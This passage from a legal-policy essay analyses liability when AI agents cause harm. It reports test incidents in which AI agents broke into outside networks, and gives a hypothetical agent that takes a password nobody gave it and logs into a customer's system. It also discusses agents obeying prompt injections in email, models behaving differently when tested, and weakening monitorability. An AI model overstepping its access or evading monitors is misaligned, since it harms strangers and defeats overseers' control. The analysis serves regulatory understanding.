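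The order the nonprofits want would also be hard to enforce. A ban on new models is clearer than the FTC's order that LabMD be reasonable, but the companies and the nonprofits would soon disagree about whether an update to an existing model counts as a new one. A narrower order would have a better chance. For example, a judge could forbid a company from testing agents' hacking abilities on computers connected to the internet, and it would be easy to check whether the company obeyed.

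### When an AI agent harms strangers

Companies were running such tests in 2026. In July an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. According to the nonprofits, OpenAI did not discover this until days later. In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on four cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

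In these incidents the developers ran the agents themselves, so they were also the deployers and could not blame a customer for using the model badly. But they held no financial licence for this work, and the companies whose systems the agents entered had not bought anything from them.

The American ban on unfair practices may protect some people who are not the developer's customers. It requires an injury to consumers, but the injured consumers do not have to be the defendant's own customers. The FTC won its case against Neovi even though the victims of the fraudulent cheques had never dealt with the company. The same reasoning could cover a patient whose medical records an escaped agent had opened. A hacked company would less easily count as a consumer. If the agent only looked at files, the developer could also argue, as D-Link did, that nobody suffered substantial injury.

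The statute is also limited to practices "in or affecting commerce", and a developer could argue that testing a model it had not sold to anyone falls outside that limit. MLex (2026) reports that some observers see a possible mismatch between consumer protection law and internal tests of noncommercial products. A regulator would answer that companies test models in order to sell them, and that breaking into another business affects commerce whatever the purpose of the test. The regulator's answer seems stronger, but neither the FTC nor a state has yet had to defend it before a judge in such a case.

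Negligence, the law that Hand applied in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, fits better because it can protect strangers. Disconnecting a test computer from the internet is a small burden compared with the harm that a hacking agent could do. However, the victim usually has to sue, and courts are often reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. A hacked company might spend more on lawyers than it could recover. Criminal hacking laws generally require intent, which a developer that made a configuration error would lack.

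British data protection law covers part of the gap, because it binds developers that handle personal data whether or not they hold a licence. It would not help a company that lost only its own commercial files. The ICO has made enquiries about incidents during tests but has found nobody in breach.

American state attorneys general responded most forcefully, telling OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced. If those reports are accurate, they matter for the same reason as the warnings from Nationwide's own staff.

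A coalition led by Iowa asked OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. It also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show they were under control, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. Alabama went further and began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws by failing to ensure its products were safe, as the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 21 August. Alabama then issued a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence.

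Several of these states were among the eight that sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of creating rogue models that hacked other companies and arguing that the danger to the public was foreseeable. OpenAI said it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. The claim that OpenAI exaggerated its safety testing protects people who relied on its statements. Hugging Face was attacked whether or not it had read them, so the states would need to use negligence or the broader ban on unfairness to protect companies in its position.

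### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
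|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies, and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The best argument for relying on existing law is that it is already in force. Alabama used laws it already had to open its investigation about a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until about July 2028. Broad laws are also harder to evade than narrow ones, such as a statute that applies only to models above a certain size.

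Developers who argued that these pending bills show a gap in consumer law would have weaker evidence than Wyndham, which lost a similar argument based on data security laws that Congress had passed. The three proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place, so passing one would not necessarily end the suits against OpenAI.

The case for a new statute is strongest where existing law gives outsiders the least protection. Under the SAFE AI Act, Hugging Face would not have to show that it was a consumer or that OpenAI's test was a commercial activity. A single sentence in a statute could have much the same effect by requiring anyone who runs an AI agent to take reasonable care that it does not harm others. This would be a general duty, and judges could use experts to decide what it required, as Justice Rofe proposed in the RI Advice case.

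Other parts of the bills would add what a general duty cannot, such as the MONITOR Act's requirement that the government examine a model before its release. Under a duty of reasonable care, a regulator usually acts after a failure, and often only after somebody has suffered a loss. Discussing the state investigations with MLex, the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend said that transparency should ideally come before a serious incident. A penalty and an order to repair the system may be enough for a stolen payment, but they would be of little use after a harm too large for the insurance industry to cover, a possibility Anthropic itself described to investors.

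## Which features of AI agents could defeat such a case?

The case against the invented broker was easy to make because a manager had switched off a control that the broker's own policy required. A firm that tested its agent, kept its controls running and still lost clients' money would have a much stronger defence, even if the duty plainly applied to it. It could dispute what the duty required, whether anyone could have foreseen the agent's behaviour, whether a better control would have helped, and whether the agent did more good than harm overall.

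### When the experts disagree

Justice Rofe's test is what a reasonable specialist would have done, so the firm's best argument is that specialists in AI agents do not yet agree and that their advice goes out of date within months. Official sources support this. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several practices for managing its risks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that industry and governments still have to establish best practice, which could later inform formal standards. AISI was writing about the companies that build the most advanced models, and a broker could fairly argue that a court should not expect it to know what those companies do not.

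Legal scholars are still proposing standards too. *Acting with AI* (2026) recommends a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that would require developers to build in points where the agent stops for confirmation and to keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct when it strayed from its task. The firm's barrister would argue that such proposals are evidence that no standard exists yet.

However, the Federal Court of Australia decides for itself whether controls are adequate, so disagreement between experts does not settle a case. A better reply is that the most important controls are much older than AI agents. Banks limited who could move money and required second signatures long before they had computers. APRA also tells firms to apply globally recognised control frameworks to AI, so it assumes that suitable ones exist.

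AISI's own experience supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Restricting internet access is an ordinary network security measure, and FIIG's agreed list of measures included it.

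These replies work best against a firm that left a control out. They are weaker where the firm had the control and the dispute is about how strict it should have been. For example, everyone may agree that an agent should have limited access, but an agent that answers any client's questions needs to read every client's file, as a human clerk would. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether it should also be able to change those files. If the firm considered the question and made a choice that some competent specialists would defend, it would probably win on that point.

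The firm could also argue that it did what its competitors did. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites *The T.J. Hooper* against this defense. As in that case, though, a regulator's argument would be much stronger with evidence that some firms already restricted their agents more tightly when the failure occurred.

### Unpredictable acts and foreseeable risks

An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this makes negligence hard to apply to users, because they cannot always foresee what the agent will decide. Suppose a firm tells an agent to collect overdue invoices. A customer ignores the agent's emails, so it takes a password from an old message, logs in to the customer's accounts system and approves the invoice. Nobody at the firm imagined it would do this, and the FCA accepts that failing to prevent an unforeseeable risk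 does not breach Principle 3.

The usual reply is that a firm need only foresee the kind of harm, not its details. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, took this view in July 2026 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UKJT thought a developer or deployer was "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The statement does not bind courts and concerns private claims for damages, but a tribunal hearing an FCA case might well reason about fault in the same way.

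In FIIG's case, the Federal Court of Australia considered general kinds of risk. The agreed facts listed consequences of an attack, such as outsiders downloading data or impersonating clients, and nobody asked whether FIIG could have predicted the particular intruder or method.

The main dispute would be about how broadly to describe the kind of failure that must be foreseeable. A description as broad as "an agent does something harmful" makes every failure foreseeable and the requirement of fault meaningless, while one as narrow as "an agent approves its own invoice in a customer's accounts system" makes no failure foreseeable. A sensible description would help a firm choose a precaution. "An agent uses a password that nobody gave it for the task" is specific enough, because a firm that thought of it could keep passwords out of the files the agent reads.

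Events in 2026 also made many kinds of misbehaviour easier to foresee. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* accepts that users may become easier to hold liable as such dangers become commonly known. A firm could still reply that several of these incidents happened while developers were testing powerful models, and that an agent for collecting invoices is a different sort of system.

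Unforeseeability is an even weaker defence for ordinary errors. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) discusses lawyers who filed court documents containing citations that AI had invented. It argues that such inventions can be a calculable result of a model's design and the text it receives, which makes them a foreseeable engineering risk. A firm can know that some of its agent's answers will be wrong without knowing which ones. Two scholars discussed in *Operational Agency* would go further and treat whatever the algorithm itself can predict as foreseeable. Under this proposal, which is not settled law, a careful firm might have to ask its agent what could go wrong before letting it act.

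If a criminal deceives the agent, the firm can also blame the criminal. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT compared AI with a knife, whose maker is not generally liable for a stabbing. But the UKJT made an exception for those who could and should have prevented the misuse. This exception will often apply to deployers, because they decide what their agents can access.

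### How well can anyone test or monitor an agent?

A firm that tested its agent and monitored it in use would argue that it had done as much as anyone could. Recent evidence suggests that such testing and monitoring may achieve little.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) found that models developed over 24 months became far more capable but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, and barely at all on GAIA, a test for general assistants. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time they attempted a task, but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal, because checking an account before paying it is much safer than paying first. Models have improved since the paper was published, but it still gives a firm good reason not to rely on a single successful trial.

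Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent will do with real clients' money.

Monitoring an agent in use is meant to catch what testing misses. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported on AISI's tests of frontier models before their release. It calls an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. It found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this kind of oversight is more important because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will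 always behave as intended.

A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write out as they work. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how training affects this kind of monitoring. Better base models could do more reasoning without writing it down, and some later training could give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

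Not all the evidence is bad. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that attacks by prompt injection were succeeding less often over time, and that developers were layering safeguards so that one could make up for another's failure. Some invented figures show why layers help, and when they do not. Suppose a filter misses 10% of hidden instructions, and a monitor misses 10% of the bad payments that result:

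10% × 10% = 1%

If an agent and its monitor each fail to stop 10% of attacks, and they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent and the same trick fools both, the figure could be close to 10%.

The firm would argue that its failure to catch the agent was nobody's fault, since testing and monitoring are unreliable and "adequate" cannot mean better than the state of the art. This is a fair answer to a charge that its tests or monitoring were poor, but not to a charge that the agent had too much power. If experts know these safeguards are unreliable, a careful firm limits what the agent can do when both fail. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and names financial services among the settings where an agent's mistakes could be serious. A regulator could cite it against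 any firm whose only safeguard was a monitor.

The reply can go too far, because the FCA expects agents to make payments even though monitoring is imperfect. A court would more likely ask whether the remaining risk was acceptable for the business, as Justice Rofe did with cyber risk.

### Would the control have stopped it?

The firm may be unable to explain why its agent acted, and may argue that the missing control would have made no difference. That argument would not defeat ASIC's case, because section 912A requires neither loss nor causation, and an "increased chance" of stopping the theft was enough to support FIIG's agreed penalty. It matters more when clients sue for their losses, or when the FTC brings a case, since the FTC must link the practice to an actual or likely injury.

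In a private claim under English law, the claimant must usually show that the loss would not have happened "but for" the defendant's failure. Freshfields reports that the UKJT thought this test flexible enough for AI, but expected problems of evidence where a system is too opaque for anyone to establish what would have happened without the failure.

An example shows how fine the margin can be. An agent has obeyed hidden instructions in an email, and the client says that the firm should have added a warning to the agent's standing instructions. Investigators replay the email 20 times without the warning, and the agent obeys 7 times. With the warning, it obeys 3 times. If the warning never makes matters worse, the chance that it would have prevented a theft that did occur is:

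(7 − 3) ÷ 7 ≈ 57%

The client wins, because prevention was more likely than not. If the agent had obeyed once more in the second set, the probability of prevention would be 43% and the client would lose. Twenty replays are too few to settle a difference that small, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone runs them.

A control outside the agent avoids most of this. If the payment system refuses any transfer above A$10,000, the A$4 million payment fails however the agent reasons, so a claimant does not need to understand the model. Human approval falls between the two, because the result depends on how carefully the clerk reads the request.

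English courts sometimes relax the usual rule. The *Fairchild* exception applies where the defendant materially increased the risk of harm, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes. Another exception covers harm to which several wrongdoers contributed. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, which negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The same reasoning might apply if several firms' trading agents all sold the same share and crashed its price, though courts have mostly applied this exception to industrial disease and medical negligence. It would not help the client above, whose loss came through one firm's agent.

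American claimants can sometimes rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this doctrine as presuming carelessness where an accident ordinarily happens only through negligence, so that the defendant has to prove adequate care. One wrong payment by an AI agent would not qualify, because agents make mistakes even when careful firms run them. An agent that emptied every client's account overnight might qualify, because it is hard to see how a careful firm could have let that happen.

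### Models the deployer cannot see inside

A broker that buys an agent cannot inspect the underlying model and may not know when the developer changes it. APRA found that firms' dependence on outside models, training data and their suppliers' own suppliers was often opaque, which limited their ability to assess performance and security independently. Their contracts seldom dealt specifically with audit rights, model changes or incident notification. A small broker has less bargaining power and would probably do no better.

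APRA expects firms to obtain enough transparency to understand a model's behaviour and any material changes to it. A small firm could reasonably call this unrealistic. It would have a weaker argument if it used opacity to excuse the harm, because it knew the agent was opaque when it bought it. Even without that transparency, the firm could restrict the agent's access, test it again after each announced update, and keep a way to work without it.

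Similarly, in English private law, an organisation with a "non-delegable" duty stays liable even if it hands the work to someone else. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the UKJT's example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask a court to make the developer contribute. Such duties are rare in private law, but a licensee's duties under section 912A work in much the same way.

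Contributions from others in the supply chain may be hard to get. According to Freshfields, the UKJT thought that developers of general-purpose models were less likely to be liable when customers used the models in unforeseeable or insufficiently tested ways, and that contracts would usually determine who bears a loss within the supply chain. A broker that accepted the vendor's standard terms may have given up its claim.

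An agent's opacity could still defeat a case where the vendor misled the deployer. If the vendor supplied false test results, and a broker had no reason to doubt them and found nothing wrong in its own trials, the broker could argue that it had taken reasonable care. A regulator would then have to rely on the access and payment limits that the broker itself set for the agent. Equifax Ltd could not make this argument, because it knew that its parent was slow to install security updates.

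### An agent that makes fewer mistakes than people

Under the American test, a practice is not unfair if its benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. A firm could concede that its agent caused a serious loss and still argue that customers were better off with the agent.

Suppose a broker makes 100,000 payments a year. Clerks send one in 1,000 to the wrong place and the agent one in 5,000, at an average cost of A$5,000 each. The agent also has a 5% yearly chance of losing A$4 million to a thief. Checking only first-time payees costs A$30,000 and cuts that chance to 1%, while approving every large payment costs A$300,000 and cuts it to 0.5%. Leaving other costs aside:

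| Arrangement | Average errors | Average theft | Cost of the control | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks only | A$500,000 | None | None | A$500,000 |
| Agent, no check | A$100,000 | A$200,000 | None | A$300,000 |
| Agent, new payees checked | A$100,000 | A$40,000 | A$30,000 | A$170,000 |
| Agent, all large payments approved | A$100,000 | A$20,000 | A$300,000 | A$420,000 |

Even with no check, the agent is A$200,000 a year better than the clerks, so an FTC claim that replacing them was unfair should fail. The FTC would do better to challenge the missing check on new payees. The agent's lower error rate does not justify leaving out that check, because the broker could have had both. The benefits defence does work against a claim that the broker should have used the more expensive control, which would use up most of what the agent saves.

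*Law Proofing the Future* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to judge AI against both people and other algorithms. An agent that outperformed the clerks could then still be unreasonable if a safer one was available. According to Freshfields, the UKJT accepted that professionals may sometimes fall short by failing to use AI where a competent peer would have. A firm could cite that view to argue that refusing to deploy an agent also carries risks.

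But average error rates can mislead. Clerks usually make unrelated mistakes, whereas an agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the error for every client before anyone notices. The firm would therefore also need evidence about its worst days. Under section 912A and Principle 3, which contain no express balancing test, a low average error rate would be evidence of competence but would not excuse a missing control.

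### When the penalty comes too late

A regulator that overcomes all these defences still acts after the harm. Nearly two years and nine months passed between the first theft of FIIG's data and the court's orders, and about four years between the theft at Fortnum's practice and its penalty. A fine does not recover data that a thief has published. Knight Capital's software lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, too quickly for any court to intervene.

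ASIC and the FCA can act before harm occurs, but an incident came first in each of ASIC's three cybersecurity cases and in the main British technology fines, probably because incidents are how regulators learn where to look. Incidents may become a less dependable way to learn this, because no case begins if nobody notices what an agent did or can reconstruct it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists incident investigation among the forms of oversight that could degrade as AI advances.

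Penalties also have to outweigh the gains from carelessness. Take a broker that saves A$300,000 a year by not having people approve large payments, which raises the yearly chance of a A$4 million theft from 0.5% to 5%. Assume that it would have to repay its clients and pay a A$3.3 million penalty:

4.5% × (A$4 million + A$3.3 million) ≈ A$330,000

The broker comes out slightly ahead by keeping the approvals. If ASIC pursues only one such theft in three, the average penalty falls to A$1.1 million:

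4.5% × (A$4 million + A$1.1 million) ≈ A$230,000

A broker that cared only about money would now drop the approvals but keep the A$30,000 check on new payees, so penalties of this size can enforce cheap precautions better than expensive ones.

Penalties work worst when the possible loss exceeds the firm's net assets. Justice Derrington put FIIG's A$2.5 million penalty at about 20% of its net assets, which implies net assets of about A$12.5 million. FIIG looked after at least A$2.99 billion for its clients, roughly 240 times as much. If a firm of that size gave an AI agent control of client assets and the agent lost 1% of them, the loss of about A$30 million would be more than twice the firm's net assets. The owners cannot lose more than their investment, so the threat of a larger penalty would not deter them further, and clients would bear whatever the insurers did not.

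When many firms share a model, each firm's duty covers only its own part of the risk. Reviews like APRA's suit this problem better because they compare firms before an incident. APRA also plans to deal with AI suppliers as part of its supervision. ASIC has thousands of licensees and cannot examine each one's agents in the same way.
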